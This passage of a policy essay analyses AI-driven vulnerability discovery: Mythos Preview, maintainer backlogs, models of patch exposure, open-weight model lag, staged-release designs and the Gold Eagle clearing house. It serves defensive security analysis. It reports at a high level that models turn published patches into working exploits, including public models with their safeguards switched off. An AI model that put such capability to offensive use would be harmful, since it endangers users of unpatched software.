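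Microsoft's totals are the strongest public evidence that a large organisation can turn AI's finds into fixes, but not all of those fixes came from Glasswing. Microsoft built its own search system, MDASH, which runs several models, and outside researchers using AI also sent in reports. MDASH accounted for only 16 of the flaws fixed in May. Microsoft (2026) wrote that the models were finding more problems "in code we have already studied closely", mostly of familiar kinds. Similarly, new methods kept finding old bugs in Firefox.

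Companies that fix their own code have an advantage over the open-source maintainers who receive Anthropic's reports, because they employ the people who do the fixing and nobody has to convince an outside maintainer that the bug is real. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, customers used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code. Open-source maintainers took more than five months to patch 532 of the flaws Anthropic reported. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic did not say how many customers took part or how serious their bugs were.

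Even large companies leave many findings unchecked. In *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability findings*, Zorz (2026) reported a survey of 214 experts in which nearly half of the large enterprises closed or shelved findings they had not verified, while their backlogs grew. Some of these findings may be false alarms, but others may be vulnerabilities that an attacker's model will later find.

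### Maintainers with more reports than time

Much of the open-source code inside commercial products depends on a few volunteers. By May, some of them had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. The company then had 827 confirmed serious vulnerabilities it had not yet reported.

Each report takes up a maintainer's time, even if it is wrong. Somebody has to reproduce the fault, decide whether an attacker could reach it, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and release it. AI-written patches don't yet remove this work, since about half of those in 1Password's experiment left the flaw in place or added another.

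Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity bugs only as public issues, Cornelißen notes, because of what the project called an "avalanche" of reports. Handling a bug in private takes extra effort, and the maintainers now do it only for serious ones. As a result, attackers can read about the minor bugs as soon as the maintainers can. Like the Linux kernel's rule about bugs found with AI, this policy gives up some secrecy to save time.

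Maintainers who can fix only some of the bugs they receive need severity ratings to decide where to start, but Claude tends to rate bugs as more severe than maintainers do. According to Garrity, among ledger entries that both had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. A maintainer who trusted Claude's ratings would therefore treat nearly everything as urgent. Reviewers hired by Anthropic also disagreed with many of the model's ratings. Of 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical by May, they agreed with the rating for 62 per cent.

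On 8 October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, an opt-in service that scans open-source projects for free and sends the results to their maintainers without human review. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explained that the company had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and was still short of reviewers. By 2 November, the backlog had grown, with almost 9,000 more candidates and only about 400 more reviews.

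Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes the scanner as built for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Maintainers can specify what to test, which inputs to distrust and how to rate severity. Later scans look for new flaws as well as ones missed earlier. Unchecked findings carry no 90-day deadline, although one may start if Anthropic later confirms the bug through its usual process. Projects can pause the reports or leave the service.

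OpenSSL seems to be one such project. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Pogorelec that Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, were as good as those from people and sometimes better, especially when they came with a working exploit that let an engineer confirm the bug at once. Projects with nobody to read the reports gain nothing from the scanner, and flaws may go unfixed longest there.

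Sending unchecked findings moves the bottleneck from Anthropic to the maintainers. By October the company had sent nearly 5,000 of them to projects that had asked for all findings. In November the dashboard listed 3,225, after Anthropic had stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. If the two totals are comparable, about a third of the unchecked reports were duplicates or mistakes, and maintainers had to deal with them before Anthropic noticed.

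Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI search for bugs in open-source projects and checks every finding before reporting it. He says his team reported 120 flaws in 15 projects and that 80 per cent have been fixed, and he credits the checking. His average of eight reports per project is close to Anthropic's seven and a half across 680 projects, so the number of reports alone doesn't explain why 80 per cent of his have been fixed and 12 per cent of Anthropic's. Checking probably helps, but he may also have picked projects with active maintainers, and some projects received dozens of reports from Anthropic, which its average doesn't show.

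Money can buy some capacity. In August Anthropic announced a fund of $35 million in usage credits for organisations that patch open-source software or automate the work. It also supports the Open Source Security Foundation's effort to help maintainers sort incoming reports. But the credits pay for computing, and maintainers say they are short of time.

### Why a published fix can raise the risk for a while

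In the equation for the attacker's arsenal, each published fix adds to the flaws the attacker learns of and removes none until the owners of the target machines update. When Rescorla made this trade-off central to his case against bug-hunting, turning a patch into an attack took a skilled person.

Models have made that step faster and cheaper, as Ament and colleagues found with Firefox's fixes. Microsoft's monthly releases include an exploitability index, which rates how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw. One analyst told Krebs on Security (2026) that the index "is centered around humans, not AI tools". If a flaw was rated unlikely to be exploited because writing the exploit would take an expert weeks, that rating may now be too low.

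The credit-rating company Moody's found that organisations typically take three months to patch even vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, according to an October headline in Poireault's magazine.

A simple model shows how the two delays interact. Suppose that owners install a fix at a steady rate, so that half of the remaining machines update in every period of *h* days, and that a working attack appears *d* days after the fix. The average machine is then exposed for

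(*h* ÷ 0.693) × 2^(−*d*/*h*) days.

The table compares an attack that takes a month to build with one that takes a day.

| Half of the machines update within | Still open when the attack appears after 30 days | Still open when it appears after 1 day | Average exposure, attack after 30 days | Average exposure, attack after 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 5% | 91% | half a day | 9 days |
| 30 days | 50% | 98% | 22 days | 42 days |
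| 90 days | 79% | 99% | 103 days | 129 days |

Faster attacks increase exposure proportionally most for owners who update quickly. Those who update within a week used to be nearly safe, because most of them finished before an attack existed, and their exposure rises about eighteenfold. Exposure rises by a quarter for owners who take three months, who were already badly exposed. Updating quickly is still well worth it, because even with faster attacks the fast group has a fourteenth of the slow group's exposure.

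The model leaves out machines that nobody ever updates, such as old cameras and factory equipment whose makers have stopped supporting them. If 5 per cent of a million machines never install the fix, then even among fast updaters, about half of the machines still open after 30 days will stay open for good. Each later fix adds another flaw that works on those 50,000 machines, so a programme that publishes thousands of fixes gives attackers more ways to break into them.

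How many machines fall into this group depends on the software. When the flaw is in a cloud service, the provider can fix it for everyone at once. According to *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday* (Otto, 2026), Microsoft's November release covered its cloud platform, Azure, as well as Windows and Office, so some of the fixes in those large totals did not need to be installed by customers. At the other extreme, when the flaw is in a library like wolfSSL, the makers of each device must take the corrected version, build it into their own software and persuade their customers to install it.

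Bundling also helps, because an owner who installs one monthly Windows update receives all of that month's Windows fixes. A release with 1,000 fixes need not take ten times as long to install as one with 100. But the larger release has more changes that could break something, so organisations that test updates before installing them will have more to test.

Developers have responded by releasing fixes more often. Adobe moved to two security bulletins a month in July, and Cisco, Mozilla and Oracle also shortened their cycles, as Chris Goettl of the software company Ivanti told Krebs on Security. Shorter cycles reduce the time between a fix appearing in public source code and becoming available to users, but owners still have to install it. Anthropic therefore advised organisations to shorten their own patch testing and to rely on protections that don't depend on a patch arriving in time, such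 as stricter default settings, a second proof of identity at login and detailed logs.

Disclosure deadlines can add to the risk. If a finder publishes a flaw after 90 days and the maintainers have not fixed it, attackers can read about it while users are still vulnerable. From January, Anthropic's target for serious flaws falls to 30 days. A short deadline makes sense if attackers will soon find the same bug anyway, as Tarreau believes they will with kernel bugs found using AI. But if few people search a small project for bugs and its only maintainer is months behind, publishing could give attackers a flaw they would not have found.

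### How few of the flaws attackers have used

VulnCheck compared its list of 442 vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic with its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. It found two matches, or 0.45 per cent. The Hacker News identifies them as a flaw in Ghost, a website publishing system, that let attackers send commands to its database, and a flaw in Rejetto HTTP File Server that let them forge a user's session. VulnCheck presents the figure as evidence that the danger described at Glasswing's launch "isn't adding up".

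Two cases in 442 are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If each flaw had the same chance of being used, the result would be compatible with any true rate between about 0.05 and 1.6 per cent. Attackers also use few vulnerabilities of any origin. When Microsoft released 1,093 fixes in November, it knew of attacks on one of the flaws, and when it released 974 in September, it knew of attacks on two. Microsoft's counts cover only attacks that came before the fix, while VulnCheck's also covers later ones, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but they show that a rate below 1 per cent is not unusual.

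The list had 300 entries in late September, so about a third of the 442 had been public for six weeks or less when VulnCheck counted again. The number of exploited flaws was two both times. Over those weeks, at least, publishing 142 more flaws did not set off the attacks that Rescorla's argument would predict. Attackers may still use some of them, since organisations often leave flaws unpatched for months.

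The catalogue can include only attacks that somebody noticed and reported. It is more likely to miss a spy who uses a flaw against three carefully chosen targets than a criminal who breaks into thousands of websites. The vulnerabilities behind the private exploits that RAND studied went undiscovered by outsiders for nearly seven years on average, so quiet use can continue for years.

A low exploitation rate could also mean that defenders succeeded. Developers were told about nearly all the flaws on the list before the public was, and a fix was usually available by then. If defenders repaired the flaws before attackers learned of them, few attacks would follow. But the rate would also be low if attackers would never have found the flaws. The fixes were worth making in the first case but not in the second, and the exploitation rate can't distinguish between them.

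VulnCheck's list also doesn't cover the flaws that would matter most in an attack now. More than 4,000 bugs that Anthropic has reported remain unpatched, and most have no public record linking them to the company. If an attacker independently found and exploited one of those, the list would miss it until someone published the link to Anthropic.

A more informative measure would be the share of flaws attackers were caught using in 2026 that a defender's model had already found. For the flaws already found, researchers could also ask how long the fix had been waiting. Anthropic's ledger would allow part of this check, because each hash commits the company to what it had found.

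VulnCheck's figure is more useful for deciding which fixes to install first. Of the 300 flaws on the September list, 180 were rated high or critical, and attackers had used at most two of them. An organisation that rushed to install all 180 fixes would have done nearly all of that work for flaws that nobody was seen using, and it could not have known in advance which flaws attackers would use.

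## What this implies for staged release of capable models

A head start helps only if defenders can find a flaw, fix it and get the fix installed before attackers have an equally capable model. This head start ends mainly because of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their makers can't ban a user or withdraw a copy, and users can strip out the safeguards.

### How long a head start lasts

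In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the best closed models. Two government bodies had already tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. The institute had measured lags of six to ten months for most of 2025. Its American counterpart, CAISI, found GLM-5.2's cyber skills comparable to those of Claude Opus 4.6, also a four-month lag.

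These figures describe how quickly open models copied ordinary progress, but Mythos Preview was an unusual jump. Epoch AI estimated that it was seven months ahead of the trend (plausible range three to 13) on tests that mostly measure exploit-building. If open models copy the jump as fast as they copied earlier progress, they should have matched Mythos Preview between early October and early November 2026, and the head start that began in April is already over. If they stay on the old trend, they will match it about seven months later, in May or June 2027. AISI warned that its measurements can't determine which will happen.

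Lags measured between release dates also leave out the time models spend inside a company. American developers often hold a model for months before releasing it, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, so their real lead over Chinese developers is longer. A developer could give defenders a longer head start by sharing the model with them as soon as it works.

Z.ai has also tried a staged release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that the company was giving GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. By 16 October, Epoch AI was describing the model as open-weight, so those partners had at most nine weeks of early access.

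Developers usually get 90 days to fix a vulnerability before it is disclosed, and organisations typically take another three months to install even urgent fixes. Together, these steps take up 180 days of a 198-day head start (six and a half months). The table shows how long defenders can keep searching if they want half of all machines to have the fix before the head start ends. The browser row assumes that developers need two weeks to write a fix and that half of users install it within another week.

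| Software | Report to fix | Fix to half of machines | Search time, 4-month head start | 6½ months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser that updates itself | 14 days | 7 days | 101 days | 177 days | 344 days |
| Business software, 30-day fix | 30 days | 90 days | 2 days | 78 days | 245 days |
| Business software, 90-day fix | 90 days | 90 days | none | 18 days | 185 days |

Browser makers can therefore spend most of even a short head start searching for vulnerabilities. A company whose customers take three months to update would have to find nearly all of its vulnerabilities in the first few weeks, unless the head start lasts 12 months, the top of Anthropic's forecast. From January, Anthropic will shorten the deadline for fixing serious flaws to 30 days, which gives that company 60 more days to search if developers can meet the deadline.

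### Whether cheaper models find the same bugs

Attackers don't have to wait for an equally capable model if a cheaper one already finds the same bugs. In June, Schneier complained that the press had made it common wisdom that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, "which is just not true". One of his readers objected that nobody could rule that out without the data Anthropic was withholding.

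Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* reports that Davi Ottenheimer, who runs the security consultancy flyingpenguin, called the talk of danger around Mythos "regulatory capture", meaning that a company uses fear to win rules in its own favour. Flyingpenguin's *Seventy-Five Cents Gets You an Anthropic Mythos Killer* describes how he tried to support this view by running two of Anthropic's cheaper public models on code from the Mythos launch announcement. Haiku 4.5 surveyed the code and Sonnet 4.6 examined the suspicious parts. In two minutes, and for 74.5 cents, they reported eight flaws, two of which matched bugs that Anthropic had credited to Mythos.

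Ottenheimer had not verified the other six and acknowledged that some might be false alarms. He also knew in advance that the code contained serious bugs, whereas Mythos had to find them among a lot of code that had none. His test shows that a cheap model can recognise some of these bugs when pointed at the right code, but he did not try to build exploits.

*Needles and haystacks*, by Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tested how much it helps to point a model towards a bug. Semgrep asked other models to find a bug that Mythos had discovered. At first none found it. When Semgrep gave them only the function containing the bug, they came closer, but they identified it reliably only when given a precise description of how it worked. AISLE reported that small open models could recognise Anthropic's showcase bugs, but Semgrep says AISLE gave its models this kind of help.

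Other evidence favours the critics more strongly. According to flyingpenguin's *Got Local?*, Niels Provos found new zero-days with Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.1 for $30 to $150 per project. He also found an old OpenBSD bug that he had written himself. He built a system that directed the models' work step by step, much as the Arizona State team did when it found about 1,000 Linux kernel bugs with older models. Another researcher ran AISLE's tool on a single consumer graphics card and added a step that checked whether an attacker could reach each suspected flaw. This reduced the candidates from thirty to five, with the real bug still among them.

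Mozilla's results don't settle the dispute because, as Ottenheimer complained, the company never ran an older model and Mythos over the same files with the same budget. Mozilla said its system had already found an "impressive amount" of unknown flaws with Opus 4.6. Switching to Mythos Preview made the system better at finding bugs, building test cases that prove them and explaining their effects. Engineers can easily swap models in the system, so Mozilla could still run the comparison.

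Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was clearly ahead at building exploits, but its lead at finding bugs was uncertain. It thought the model's advantage in finding bugs came mostly from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which bugs matter. Cloudflare, which used the model as a Glasswing partner, describes the same advantage. It says ordinary models' "possibly" and "in theory" findings vastly outnumber their solid ones, so people waste time dismissing them. Mythos Preview was clearly better, particularly at combining several flaws into a working demonstration.

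If the critics are right that public models can find many of the Glasswing bugs, attackers could already have found them too, and restricting Mythos gave defenders little lead in finding bugs. The surge in fixes would then have come mainly from money and organised effort, which defenders could have used with public models without waiting for Mythos.

Restricting the model could still have delayed attackers at the next step, which is turning a bug into a working attack. Mythos Preview did this far more often than Opus 4.6 on the same Firefox bugs. Ottenheimer notes that the security firm Calif.io built a working exploit with Opus 4.6 in four hours, so skilled people could already do it with a public model, but the Firefox comparison suggests that the restricted model made it far more routine. The same skill helps defenders check findings faster, because a working exploit proves that a bug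 is real. Exclusive access probably helped them more with the backlog of unchecked findings than with finding new bugs.

### How much of the arsenal the fixes remove

Suppose that attackers who get an equal model would find a certain set of flaws. Defenders have already found a share *c* of that set, and users have fixes for a share *q* of those finds in time. The share that attackers keep is

1 − *c* × *q*.

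Nobody has measured *c* for attackers, but a value of 0.8 would fit the idea that people using similar models find similar bugs. Maintainers had patched 12 per cent of reported open-source flaws by November. If *c* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.12, attackers keep 1 − (0.8 × 0.12), or about 90 per cent, of their exploitable flaws. If *q* rises to 0.9, they keep 28 per cent.

The two shares matter equally in the formula, but *q* has much more room to grow than *c*. If *q* stayed at 0.12, a perfect search (*c* = 1) would reduce what attackers keep from 90 to only 88 per cent. Doubling *q* to 0.24 with *c* unchanged would reduce it to 81 per cent.

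A fix also has to be installed, so *q* is the share of flaws that developers fix multiplied by the share of machines on which owners install the fix. The next table uses a *c* of 0.8 throughout. Apart from the 12 per cent, the figures are assumptions chosen to show how targets differ.

| Target | Flaws fixed | Machines with the fix | *q* | Attackers keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service | 90% | 100% | 0.90 | 28% |
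| Browser that updates itself | 95% | 95% | 0.90 | 28% |
| Business software that customers update | 90% | 50% | 0.45 | 64% |
| Volunteer project | 12% | 50% | 0.06 | 95% |
| Old device that nobody updates | any | 0% | 0 | 100% |

Browser makers and cloud providers can therefore use early access to greatly reduce the number of vulnerabilities attackers can exploit, since they control both the fixes and the updates. The same model and search achieve almost nothing for volunteer projects. Many critical devices are in the last row. Chauvin notes that some can't be updated, and that owners of the rest have good reason to hesitate to update them, since a faulty CrowdStrike update in 2024 showed how much damage an update can do.

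The formula is too favorable to defenders in one respect, because it leaves out what attackers learn from the fixes. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for Firefox, and the model built working attacks from eight of them without human help. From 21 patches for the Windows kernel, whose source code is not public, it built eight attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. With their safeguards switched off, Anthropic's public models also built working attacks, but fewer.

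Suppose attackers would find 100 usable flaws in a program by themselves. Defenders search first and find 300, including 80 of those 100, and developers fix 90% of the 80 and 90% of the other 220. On a machine with every fix installed, attackers can still use 28 flaws. On a machine with no fixes installed, they can use all 100 and can also study the patches for 198 flaws they would have missed. If they can turn 88 of those patches into attacks, they can use 188 flaws on that machine.

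If half of all machines have the fixes, the average machine has 108 usable flaws, slightly more than the 100 it would have had with no defensive search. The search lowers the average only if more than 55 per cent of machines install the fixes. Rescorla made the same kind of objection in 2004, and it still applies to software that people update slowly, but not to browsers, which nearly everyone updates. The objection is also weaker if an attacker needs only one flaw, because an unpatched machine with 188 flaws is then little worse off than one with 100.

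### What different release designs change

A developer can change more than a model's release date. The table applies the formula to six designs, each in a setting where it should help. All inputs are illustrative except the 12 per cent patch rate.

| Design | What changes | Attackers keep, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Wider defender access | *c* rises from 0 to 0.8 in code nobody had searched; *q* is 0.9 | 100% → 28% |
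| Money and staff for maintainers | *q* rises from 0.12 to 0.24 | 90% → 81% |
| Access tied to installed fixes | *q* rises from 0.45 to 0.81 as more customers update | 64% → 35% |
| New sweep with each model | *c* returns from 0.4 to 0.8 after attackers get a better model; *q* is 0.9 | 64% → 28% |
| Search before code ships | *q* rises from 0.12 to 1 for flaws in new code | 90% → 20% |
| Clearing house that removes repeats and mistakes | *q* rises from 0.12 to 0.18 | 90% → 86% |

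Wider access helps most where a capable company owns code that no partner has searched. In June, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the strongest tools. Glasswing then had roughly 200 member organisations. Anthropic also said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for general release. Each new member makes it more likely that someone will misuse or leak the access. Anthropic has since introduced access tiers and patch-only scanning to try to admit more defenders without giving all of them the offensive capabilities.

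Wider access does much less for a volunteer project whose maintainers are already behind. In the same June announcement, Anthropic said it would steadily shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and deploying patches, and its $35 million fund followed in August. Even if such money doubled the rate of patching, attackers would still keep four fifths of the flaws they would have found. Paid staff would have to raise *q* several times over for a volunteer project to resemble a browser.

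Anthropic's access tiers depend on what kind of security work an applicant does. A developer could instead make continued access depend on how many fixes a partner's customers had installed. A software company would then have a reason to make updating easier and to finish one batch of fixes before searching for more bugs. But companies might report only the bugs that are easy to fix, and open-source maintainers usually can't see who has installed what. The rule would suit companies that control their own updates, but most of those already have a strong reason to fix their products.

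Repeating the search with each new model protects earlier gains, which new code and attackers' better models would otherwise reduce. This takes little extra work once the tooling exists, and Mozilla calls swapping in a new model "trivial". Model developers could help by giving defenders early access to every generation, not just the first one that seems dangerous. Each search also produces more fixes to write and install, so for volunteer projects a second one may only add to the backlog.

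Searching code before it ships has the largest effect in the table, because users don't have to install patches for flaws that never reached them. It doesn't depend on a head start, but it doesn't fix code that has already shipped. Early access is therefore most useful for finding and fixing flaws in software that people already run, while teams can start checking new code with whatever public model they have.

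### Gold Eagle

The US government is attempting the approach in the last row of the table. On 14 July 2026, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearing house that collects reports of vulnerabilities and coordinates repairs. An executive order had put six officials in charge, including the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of Defense and the directors of the NSA and of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. According to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, the order asks them to keep different organisations' scans from interfering with each other, check the reported vulnerabilities, prioritise patches and help distribute them. The order also encourages AI developers to give the government early access to their models, according to Paul Hastings' *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI-Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse*.

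A clearing house could save maintainers a lot of wasted work. About a third of the unchecked reports that Anthropic sent to open-source projects seem to have been repeats or mistakes. If each of those takes as long to handle as a real bug, removing them would let maintainers fix 50% more bugs in the same time, which raises the table's figure from 0.12 to 0.18. The real gain would be smaller, because this assumes that the clearing house catches every bad report and that maintainers spend all the time saved on fixes. Gold Eagle could achieve more by ranking flaws across many projects and sending help where a fix would protect the most machines.

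Companies don't have to take part in Gold Eagle, and at the launch outsiders didn't know which ones had joined. A month later, experts told Cybersecurity Dive that they doubted a small, voluntary scheme could handle so many reports, and they questioned its funding and the Treasury's role in overseeing it. According to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, its success depends on whether companies trust it enough to share what they find. They have reason to be cautious, because a shared list of unfixed flaws would be valuable to any spy who broke in, and two of the officials in charge run organisations that use vulnerabilities for attacks. This raises the NSA's old dilemma over whether to report bugs or keep them, but with bugs that other people found.

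### The case against restricting access

Restricting a model's release gives one company a great deal of power. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), an April post on Bruce Schneier's blog, objects that Anthropic alone was deciding which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first. The company has limited staff, money and expertise, so it will miss some flaws. If one of them is in the software that runs a hospital, the people harmed will have had no say in the decision.

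Ottenheimer also objects that early access went to some of the largest technology companies, including Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Apple, which compete with many of the firms left out. Users of the model must send their source code to Anthropic, and some banks and government bodies are not allowed to send theirs to anyone. In a later post, he pointed out that access can be withdrawn, as it was in June when the US government suspended it. A model running on a defender's own computer avoids these problems, but the best such models are months behind the most capable ones.

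Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, goes further. He interprets a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, as an admission that nobody can now keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users. The measured lags support him if he means that restriction can't last, but they don't support the stronger conclusion that a delay is worthless, because a browser maker can fix many vulnerabilities in four months.

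Exclusion from the programme does not directly harm defenders until attackers get comparable models before they do. Because the public Fable model routes much security work to an older model, a small firm that hasn't gone through verification could then have weaker tools for searching its code than an attacker who has downloaded an open-weight model. A developer that restricts a model to help defenders should therefore loosen the restrictions on ordinary defensive work by the time open models catch up. Regular measurements like Epoch AI's and AISI's could show when that happens.

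Defender-first release may also push attackers to use the flaws they know about early. An attacker who expects a secret flaw to last for years can wait for a valuable target. Suppose using the flaw now is worth 1 and using it on a better target in six months would be worth 1.5. In RAND's data, outsiders found about 6 to 13 per cent of a private stockpile in a year. At that rate, the risk of losing the flaw within six months is about 5 per cent, so waiting is worth about 1.43. If the attacker instead expects defenders to find 80 per cent of these flaws and fix 90 per cent of those within six months, the risk is 72 per cent and waiting is worth 0.42. In this example, the attacker does better to use the flaw immediately whenever the risk exceeds one third.

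Nobody has reported a wave of such attacks since April, but careful attackers would try not to be noticed. The incentive comes from defenders' progress, not secrecy about the model, so releasing Mythos to everyone would have created it too. The incentive still gives developers a reason to get fixes out quickly and to avoid announcing months in advance which software they are about to search.
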